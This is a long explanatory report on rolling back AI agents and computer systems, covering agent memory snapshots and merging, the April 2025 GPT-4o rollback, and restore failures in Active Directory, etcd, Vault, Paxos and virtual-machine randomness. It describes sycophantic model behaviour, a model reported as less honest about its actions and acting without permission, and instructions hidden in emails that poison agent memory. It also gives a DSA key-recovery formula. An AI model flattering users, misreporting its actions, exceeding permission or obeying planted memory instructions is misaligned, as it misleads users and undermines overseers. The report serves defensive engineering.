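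### ChronoMem and whole-memory snapshots

An agent's long-term memory may be the part that is damaged. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a complete snapshot of this memory every time the agent writes to it. When a user asks in ordinary words to undo an update, the system searches its descriptions of past changes, picks a version and restores the whole memory to it. The model and its tools stay the same, but everything written to memory after that version is lost, so this amounts to filtering by date.

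The researchers wanted the agent to behave after a rollback as if it had never seen the later information. They had agents process long series of conversations in full, rolled back the memory and asked questions about the earlier state. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked second of three small models on most of these tests. The first column shows how much the answers overlap with the correct ones, and the second shows the share of answers that were correct.

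| Method | LoCoMo conversations | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, with an instruction to ignore later events | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Search for relevant passages, nothing restored | 28.9% | 35.5% |
| ChronoMem | 36.1% | 53.8% |

Telling a model to disregard text it could still read was a poor substitute for removing the text. If an operator left the purchasing agent's notes in place and added a warning about everything written since the upgrade, some of the old conclusions would probably still influence the agent. Larger models might follow such a warning better.

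ChronoMem was much worse at finding the right version. Its first choice was correct for 20.5% of requests on LoCoMo and 33.4% on MemoryAgentBench, and was within two versions of the right one for 31% and 58%, respectively. The agent could often still answer because neighbouring versions contain much the same material. Errors matter more in real use, because ChronoMem deletes all versions later than the one it restores. An operator could in principle rebuild the deleted versions from ChronoMem's event log, but Su and colleagues did not test this. An operator who knows the date of the fault can avoid the search by naming the version directly.

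### When the kept memory carries the fault

Suppose the operator restores the purchasing agent's weights and keeps all its notes. During the three bad weeks, the impaired version wrote that oak suppliers never agree to deliver in under 60 days, when in fact it had stopped asking. The restored version has sound judgement, but it doesn't remember the negotiations and has good reason to treat the note as a record of experience. It may then accept the same poor terms, because the notes carried the fault past the rollback.

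False information from outside and records that an attacker planted can persist in the same way. *Always-On Agents* describes how a poisoned entry can take effect long after the attacker has gone. An instruction hidden in a supplier's email might sit in the agent's notes for months before the agent acts on it. It could then be older than every checkpoint the operator would consider restoring, and a filter that removes only recent entries would miss it.

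AgentRewind and RIR face an easier version of this problem, because the model that writes a lesson is no worse than the model that reads it. But Yu and colleagues found that a wrong diagnosis sometimes sent the agent back to an approach that did not work. They also warn that an agent can draw too broad a lesson from one failure and rule out options that would have succeeded. RIR therefore records the conditions under which an attempt failed, and replaces the analysis after the next failure. If the same pattern appears in several attempts, RIR adds it to the lasting facts. This last step is risky for an agent with impaired judgement, because a consistent bias produces the same wrong lesson every time.

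The operator could filter out such lessons by source, keeping what the agent copied from delivery records and contracts and discarding the conclusions it drew itself. This works only if each entry still includes its source. *Always-On Agents* cites a 2026 experiment by Kwon in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but not its source did worse than an empty memory. Saving the source first fixed the problem.

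Many memory systems discard this information. The survey includes a small trial of seven systems on nine kinds of fault, among them poisoned tool output, a deleted fact that survives in a summary and a permission that has expired. The systems had 15 duties, such as recording a deletion or blocking an untrusted instruction. A program written to follow the trial's rules performed all 15, which shows only that all 15 could be done. Three systems that stored the original text performed seven each. Two that extracted short facts performed three and four, because the extraction removed the details about source and permission. One of these also revealed a deleted billing address.

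When an agent deletes a bad entry, it must also delete any conclusions it drew from that entry. For example, if the purchasing agent concluded from the 60-day note that it should order oak two months ahead, it must delete that rule along with the note. In a benchmark by Jung and colleagues, also cited in the survey, current systems scored 3% on updating entries that depended on a changed one.

A stricter filter removes more of the fault and more of the knowledge. Suppose a note is worth v if it is sound and does harm h if it carries the fault, and that p is the probability that it does. Keeping it pays on average if (1 − p)v > ph, which means

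p < v/(v + h)

A note of a supplier's opening hours might save the purchasing agent $20 of work if it is right and waste $20 if it is wrong, so it is worth keeping if it is more likely right than wrong. A rule about delivery terms might also save $20 but cost $500 if the impaired version invented it, so the operator should keep it only if p, the chance that the rule is wrong, is below about 4%. This suggests filtering the agent's judgements strictly and routine facts loosely, instead of using one cut-off date for both.

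A cautious filter that keeps only the entries a user explicitly approved can discard almost all of an agent's memory. According to the survey, an audit of 2,050 entries in the memories of real assistants found that the system had created 96% of them without such approval. None of the works in the survey reports how well an agent recovered after corruption, so there is little evidence on which filter best removes corrupted entries while keeping useful ones.

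### Merging two written memories

The operator may also want to combine the notes of two branches that both kept learning. Notes, unlike weights, can be merged the way programmers merge two edited copies of a document, by comparing each copy with the common ancestor and looking for entries that changed in only one copy.

| Entry | Common ancestor | Branch A | Branch B | Merged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
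| Contact at the sawmill | Lena | Lena | Marc | Marc |
| Address for invoices | Office | Factory | Factory | Factory |
| Delivery day | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Conflict |

The first row is easy only because the ancestor shows whether branch A or branch B updated the contact.

Git, the usual tool for merging branches, compares lines of text without regard to their meaning. *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (2023) points out that two instructions to analyse the latest sales data and write a report can differ in wording but ask for the same thing. Git would report a conflict between them where none exists. It can also miss a real conflict, which is more dangerous. If branch A adds a note that the sawmill no longer delivers on Fridays, and branch B adds a rule elsewhere that all oak should arrive on Fridays, Git merges both without a warning. Even identical sentences can conflict, for example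 if the agent wrote "use the usual terms" in both branches after learning different terms in each.

Version-control systems for agents have so far supported branching better than merging. *AgentGit* (Li, Ping and colleagues, 2025) lets LangGraph agents save their state, return to it and branch from it. Its main result is that it ran faster than three other frameworks on a task that involved finding and analysing research abstracts, with output of similar quality. Branching saves time because runs can share their early steps. With two options at each of four steps, running all 16 combinations from the start takes 64 steps, while branching from shared checkpoints takes 30 (2 + 4 + 8 + 16). The paper also describes a merge operation that detects and resolves conflicts, but the experiment did not test it.

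*Git Context Controller* (2025) merges two branches by writing one summary of both, which leaves the model to detect any contradiction. *MEMOIR* (2026) instructs the model more strictly to keep both entries when they conflict, with their dates or conditions, and not to choose between them. The merged text replaces the originals only if it is at least 10% shorter, keeps at least 45% of the important words, and is judged to have lost nothing in at least 60% of the votes from a panel of models. The vote matters most, because a summary can keep nearly every important word and still reverse the meaning of a sentence by dropping a "not".

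Some systems do choose between contradictory memories. *FadeMem* (2026) weakens the older one, which makes sense when facts change, but after a rollback it would favour the abandoned version's entries over sound ones from before the fault. *Memanto* (2026) instead has the agent either replace the old entry, keep it or mark both for a person to review. However, it checks for contradictions only between similar memories of the same type, so it could easily miss the clash between a note about a supplier and a rule about scheduling. The paper also reports that every method tested on MemoryAgentBench failed on contradictions that take several steps of reasoning to find.

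*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) is the most direct test of keeping conflicts visible. The system merges two memories by keeping every recorded claim from both. If two claims give different values for the same property of the same thing, such as two deadlines for one project, it shows the conflict to the agent. An operator can retract a claim by its meaning, and the retraction also applies to copies that arrive later from another branch. After a rollback, the operator could retract the 60-day claim and then merge the abandoned version's notes without bringing the claim back.

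On 282 questions with conflicting evidence, StateFuse answered 97.5% correctly, and so did a simple system that kept only the latest value. The latest value was usually right, so hiding the conflict did no harm. In a second, artificial test, agents could check a fact before acting. Those that saw both values always succeeded, while those that saw only one acted confidently on a wrong value in 40% of cases. A plain list of both values worked as well as StateFuse. When Volkov and colleagues made StateFuse decline to answer if the conflict was close, its accuracy on the 282 questions fell to 64.9%, and it still answered 2.1% wrongly.

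### From one task to months of learning

*Always-On Agents* covers 435 works, and the 27 with a rollback mechanism differ in what they can undo. Internal rollback reverts a stored fact or a summary. Workflow rollback compensates for a task that stopped halfway, for example by cancelling a booking. External rollback undoes a completed effect such as a payment. The survey treats 27 as a cautious count for internal rollback and as almost certainly too high for external rollback. AgentRewind and ChronoMem restore only files and stored text. RIR can return the whole world to an earlier state in two of its three benchmarks, but only because those worlds are simulations.

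The survey found no study that followed such an agent in production over a long period. In the engineering assignments, GPT-5.4 needed about 50 model and tool calls on average when it worked without rollback. A program flagged its mistakes at the next submission, whereas the purchasing agent's fault went unnoticed for three weeks. AgentRewind's lead was larger on assignments that took longer, but this doesn't show that it would help long-lived agents more. The researchers sorted the assignments by how long an agent took without rollback, so the long group includes many on which that agent got stuck, and going back helps most on those.

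The problem also grows with the amount of material kept. An agent that rewinds once or twice in a task carries forward a handful of notes, and a person could read them all. If each note independently had a 1% chance of carrying the fault, the chance of at least one bad note would be about 5% for five notes and over 99% for 500 notes written over three weeks. The real figure for an impaired agent is probably worse, because the same faulty judgement would have shaped many of the notes.

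## Rollbacks in deployed AI services and computer infrastructure

Researchers deliberately caused nearly all the failures in these experiments. Companies that run AI services and server networks sometimes have to restore an older version after an unplanned fault, and a few have published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within five days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates.

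| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | The fault becomes clear from early use and feedback, and late that night OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | The restore is complete, after about 24 hours |

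OpenAI took a day to restore the earlier version so that the service would stay stable. New instructions took effect faster and partly fixed the problem, which limited the harm in the meantime.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. But such trials also rely partly on these ratings, so a model trained to please raters was likely to do well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to check this, and it relied on the trial results.

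The rollback also undid some improvements. According to the 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update made GPT-4o better at choosing when to save memories and at solving problems in science, engineering and mathematics. The entry includes no scores, so the size of this loss is unknown.

### Why that restore was cheap

In the earlier formula, the loss from restoring is F + v·a + K, where F is a fixed loss, v·a is the value of the learning lost, and K is the work of dealing with promises and past actions. When OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, v was close to zero because the model's weights don't change as people use it. The earlier version lacked only the results of one round of training, and OpenAI could repeat the useful parts. K was also small, since a chatbot makes few agreements. That left mainly F, about a day's work on a service that 500 million people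 used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Some effects of the update outlasted it. Users may already have acted on its advice, and ChatGPT stores conversations and memories separately from the model. OpenAI found that these memories sometimes made sycophancy worse. Memories that the faulty version saved over the weekend could therefore have influenced the restored version, just as the purchasing agent's notes could preserve its bad judgement after a rollback. OpenAI does not mention checking for this in either of its two accounts.

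OpenAI has since reversed smaller changes. In June 2025, it deployed a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, that was meant to improve the length of answers. It rolled that version back less than a week later, after its monitoring tools detected an increase in content flags. In January 2026, it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spends thinking at two settings and accidentally lowered a third, called Extended. It restored Extended 25 days later and kept the intended reductions. The delay did not make this selective restore harder, because no learning accumulates in a setting while it is in use.

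Finding the fault before release is even less disruptive. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become less honest about its own actions and more likely to go ahead without permission. No one outside OpenAI had come to rely on the model, so the company had nothing to roll back.

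None of this shows how often AI companies restore older models, or how often it goes smoothly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list no model rollback between 22 September and 30 October 2026, but a company has little reason to announce reversing a change that few people noticed. OpenAI admits that it did too little to publicise even the April update, which it had expected to be subtle.

### Users who wanted the old version back

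OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It brought GPT-4o back after some paying subscribers complained. OpenAI (2026) later explained that these users wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

Users had been working with GPT-4o for about 15 months by then, whereas the April update had been in use for less than a week. People learn what a version is good at and build their habits around it. Comparing the two models' abilities doesn't measure this knowledge, because it is held outside the models, but a rollback can waste it too. If the purchasing agent's suppliers have got used to how the current version asks for quotes, they will have to adjust again when the old one returns, and the longer the current version has run, the more they will have to unlearn.

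OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure may understate demand, because only paying subscribers could choose a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). OpenAI had also used users' complaints to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had let users adjust how warm the models sounded. GPT-4o had not got worse, but its successors had acquired some of what people valued in it, which is another way, and a welcome one, for a backup to lose its use.

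### Intact backups that no longer work

An intact checkpoint can be impossible to restore if resources it depends on have been deleted. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, lets customers build agents that look up information in collections of documents called knowledge bases. DigitalOcean's *How to Rollback to a Previous Version of Agents* warns that a customer can return to an older version only if its knowledge bases, safety filters and connections to other agents and functions still exist. This restriction is inconvenient, but it is safer than starting an agent that has lost some of its sources without any warning.

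The backup is therefore usable only until the first of its dependencies disappears. If the purchasing agent's backup needs a price list that the client keeps for 90 days and a database connection that the client replaces after 30 days, the backup is usable for only 30 days, however well the agent has stored it. The simplest remedy is to keep each dependency for as long as any backup needs it.

Replit is a service on which an agent writes and runs software. Its checkpoints include project files, the conversation, the agent's memory and the contents of the database. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user chooses to restore it too. Restoring the live database that customers of a published app use requires a separate procedure. Leaving the database unchanged protects recent data, such as orders placed after the checkpoint, but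 it can also leave old code running on a newer database. If the agent renamed a column after the checkpoint, the restored code will fail because it uses the old name, and the agent's restored memory will have no record of the change.

Replit also lets users move forward again after a rollback. Once they make new changes, the later checkpoints become a separate branch of the project's history. DigitalOcean archives the version that a rollback replaces. Both companies keep the replaced version, which makes a mistaken rollback much easier to correct.

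An operator whose agent runs on another company's model cannot back up that model. Businesses could keep using GPT-4o in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. After that, they could restore their instructions and documents but not the model they had written them for. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, old conversations with them continued automatically on newer models. Developers kept access to GPT-4o and the GPT-5.1 models through OpenAI's API for the time being. An operator who depends on one exact version would do better with a model whose weights it can store.

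### A directory server that other servers ignore

Most of the detailed reports of failed restores come from ordinary computer infrastructure. One example is Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's user accounts, passwords and computers. Several servers, called domain controllers, each hold a copy of the directory and send each other their changes. Every controller numbers its own changes with an update sequence number (USN). Its partners record the highest number they have received from it and request only later changes.

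This fails if an administrator restores a controller by copying back an old disk image. Microsoft's *A Windows Server domain controller logs Directory Services event 2095* gives an example with three controllers. DC1 creates ten user accounts, and the administrator makes an image of its disk. DC1 then resets the ten passwords and adds ten users, ten computers and ten security groups. All these changes reach DC2 and DC3. When DC1 fails and the administrator restores the image, DC1 starts numbering its changes from 11 again.

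| Number | DC1 after the restore | DC2 and DC3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | The original ten accounts | The same ten accounts |
| 11–50 | 40 new changes | The 40 changes from before the restore |
| 51 and above | Later changes | The same later changes |

If c is the last number in the image and h is the highest number the partners have recorded, they ignore every new change n for which

c < n ≤ h

The partners don't return the missing 40 changes to DC1 either, because according to their records DC1 already has them. Once DC1 passes number 50, its new changes reach the partners again, but the gap remains. Microsoft calls this a USN rollback. The number of ignored changes, h − c, grows with each change the controller made after the image was taken, and it can reach tens of thousands. The monitoring tools report no errors, so the first sign may be an employee whose password works on one controller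 and fails on another.

The remedy is to give the restored database a new invocation ID, which identifies it to the controller's partners. Microsoft's approved restore tools do this. The partners keep a separate count for each ID, so they accept the restored controller's new changes and send it the ones it lacks. If someone bypasses the tools, a partner can still detect that the controller has reused old numbers under the same ID. The restored controller then stops accepting password changes, since it could not pass them on. In most cases, the administrator has to remove the controller from the network and set it up again, or restore a better backup.

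Virtual machines made the mistake more common, because an administrator can return one to an earlier snapshot without the software inside detecting it. Microsoft's *Safely virtualizing Active Directory Domain Services (AD DS)* describes a protection that the company added in 2012. The host system gives each virtual machine an identifier that changes when someone restores a snapshot, and the domain controller stores a copy in its database. After a restore, the database holds an old copy that doesn't match the host's new identifier. When the controller detects the mismatch, it takes a new invocation ID and discards its reserved block of account numbers, some of which it may already have given out.

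Microsoft's file-copying service, DFSR, lacks this protection. Microsoft's *DFSR no longer replicates files after restoring a virtualized server's snapshot* tells administrators never to restore a snapshot of a production server that can write files to the others. They may restore snapshots of read-only servers, because the other servers don't keep count of changes from them. For the same reason, the furniture maker can safely consult an old copy of its purchasing agent that has no authority to place orders.

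### Clients that are ahead of the restored database

A restore can also disrupt programs that read from the restored system. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, stores its settings in a small database called etcd. Every write raises etcd's revision number by one. Other programs keep their own copies of the data and request only changes made after the last revision they received. If an administrator restores a snapshot from revision 485,000 after these programs have received revision 490,000, the programs may keep outdated copies and act on settings that no longer exist.

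etcd's *Disaster recovery* recommends adding a large number, such as 1,000,000,000, to the restored revision. The number has to be larger than the count of writes since the snapshot:

increase > writes per second × age of the snapshot in seconds

At 1,500 writes per second, a week produces about 907 million writes, so a billion is enough for a week-old snapshot. A month-old snapshot would need about four billion. The administrator should also mark all earlier revisions as unavailable, which forces the programs to discard their copies and read everything again. The restored servers get new identities so that they cannot accidentally rejoin the old group.

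Raising the number takes almost no effort, however old the snapshot is, but it only makes every client accept the older data and does not recover the lost writes. The documentation of OKD, a platform built on Kubernetes, describes such a restore as a last resort and advises against it whenever the administrator can still read data from the running system.

HashiCorp Vault stores passwords and other secrets. HashiCorp's *Vault fails to unseal after snapshot restore* describes a customer who restored a snapshot from one group of Vault servers onto a second group while the first was still running. The snapshot contained the first group's network addresses, so some servers in the second group tried to join the first. The second group could not form a majority and stayed locked. HashiCorp advises customers to test restores on isolated machines.

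Restoring Vault from a snapshot also replaces its records of who has access. HashiCorp warns that the new master token an administrator gets during recovery stops working once the snapshot overwrites the system's state. The same overwrite could make an old token valid again if it was used up or revoked after the snapshot. In Zheng's experiment with reused approvals, a service that kept its own list of used approvals could reject them. That protection would fail if the operator restored the service along with the agent, because the list would also revert to its earlier state.

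### A replica that forgets its promises

Chubby, a Google service that coordinates other Google systems, typically keeps five replicas of its database on separate machines. The replicas use the Paxos algorithm to agree on each new entry. One replica acts as coordinator and first requests a promise from the others to reject messages from earlier coordinators. Each replica replies with the latest value it has accepted, if any. A value is final once a majority of replicas has accepted it.

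*Paxos Made Live* (Chandra, Griesemer and Redstone, 2007) points out that a replica that loses its disk can break promises it made earlier. Suppose that three of five replicas, A, B and C, accept the value "red". They form a majority, so red is final. C then loses its disk. A new coordinator contacts C, D and E, and none of them reports an earlier value. The coordinator can therefore propose "blue", and all three accept it. The system has now made two contradictory decisions without any malicious behavior by a replica.

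Google's remedy is to suspend the replica's vote. Each new replica leaves a marker on a separate file system. A replica that later starts with an empty disk but finds its marker must have lost its data. It then copies what it missed from the others, but makes no promises and accepts no values until it has observed a complete round of agreement that began after it started to rebuild. In the example, the new coordinator would need a reply from A or B to get a majority, and that reply would include red.

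ezyang (2011), in *Diskless Paxos crash recovery*, suggests a different remedy, which resembles the one for etcd. The replica jumps to a proposal number so high that it cannot have made any promise about it before the crash. This relies on synchronised clocks.

Google's method detects an empty disk or damaged files, but it would miss a rollback that restored a complete set of files from last week. Chandra and colleagues considered this too unlikely to handle separately, although regularly comparing all the replicas might reveal it. The catch-up mode can also hide mistakes. Engineers once misspelled the name of one replica in a group of five, and it spent all its time catching up without ever joining the group. The system appeared to work, but it could survive only one failure instead of two.

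The same paper reports a rollback that went wrong. After a new release of Chubby kept timing out, Google returned one data centre to the old software. Nobody had properly documented the procedure, the operator had never used it and no developer was present. The operator restored the wrong snapshot, and by the time the team noticed, it had lost 15 hours of data and had to rebuild several important datasets. When Google tried to upgrade the same group of replicas again a few months later, files left over from the first, failed upgrade caused the replicas to start from a months-old snapshot. Although this snapshot was far older, the engineers lost only about 30 minutes of data because they noticed the error within minutes and evidently still had the newer data.

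### Random numbers that repeat

Security experts used to recommend browsing the web inside a virtual machine, so that a user could remove any malicious software by returning to a clean snapshot. Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, showed that this rollback can weaken secure connections, which begin with a secret random number. If the browser has already prepared its random numbers when the user saves the snapshot, it can produce the same ones after every restore.

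The researchers started a browser, took a snapshot, and then visited two different websites, restoring the snapshot before each visit. Firefox sent both sites the same secret in all three trials, on Windows and on Linux. The owner of one site could therefore have decrypted the user's connection to the other. Chrome on Linux did the same if the user had visited a secure site before the snapshot. Moving the mouse 100 pixels was enough to protect Firefox, because the browser mixes mouse movements into its random numbers.

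Web servers can lose more. Some servers prove their identity with a digital signature called DSA, which needs a new random number k each time. With a secret key x and a public number q, the signature of a message m consists of r, which depends on k, and

s = (H(m) + x·r)/k (mod q)

H(m) is a number computed from the message. If a restored server signs two different messages with the same k, r is also the same, and anyone who sees both signatures can calculate

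k = (H(m₁) − H(m₂))/(s₁ − s₂) and x = (s₁·k − H(m₁))/r (mod q)

An attacker who has x can impersonate the server. Ristenpart and Yilek carried out this attack on Apache, then the most widely used software for secure web servers.

One remedy is to collect new randomness immediately before each use, but restoring a machine also returns its operating system's random number generator to an earlier state. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) found cases in which Linux's generator produced exactly the same output each time the machine resumed from the same snapshot. As an additional safeguard, Ristenpart and Yilek mix the random number with the message and the key, so that a repeated number still gives a different result for each new message. This added little computing time.

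After a rollback, the purchasing agent should take its old reference numbers from the ledger but replace any secrets or unused random numbers in its saved state. Zheng's restored agent paid twice because it generated a new reference number for an old payment, and the browser exposed its user because it reused an old secret for a new connection.

### Detecting a restore and catching up

Systems that recover safely can detect a restore from something outside the restored state, such as the host's identifier for a domain controller or the marker for a Chubby replica. They then change their identity or give up their vote until they have caught up. A system without such a sign continues from where the copy left off and starts causing damage with its next action.

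The furniture maker could copy this arrangement with a counter on its own server. The restore tool would add one to the counter at each restore, since the agent can't remember to do so, and the purchasing agent would compare the counter with the value in its saved state whenever it started. If the two differed, the agent would have no authority to order or pay until it had read the ledger and confirmed every open order with the suppliers. Restoring the agent without the tool would bypass this protection, as with the disk images of domain controllers. The waiting period would also be harder for a small firm, because Chubby has four other replicas to keep the service running, while the furniture maker would need a person to place urgent orders.

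In these systems, a restored machine can catch up because a healthy partner holds an exact copy of what it missed. DC2, for example, can send DC1 the correct password. When Google's operator restored a whole group of replicas, no healthy partner remained, and the data had to come from elsewhere. A single learning agent also has no such partner. Only the abandoned version still holds its last three weeks of learning, and that version mixes good forecasts with bad judgement. Recovering the learning means separating the two, which no controller or database has to do.

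Deployed agents are starting to accumulate state of this kind. In late September 2026, OpenAI began offering "dots", agents in ChatGPT that keep working between conversations and have their own memory and cloud computer. An account of a company rolling one back after months of use would be better evidence about learning agents than any of the cases above.
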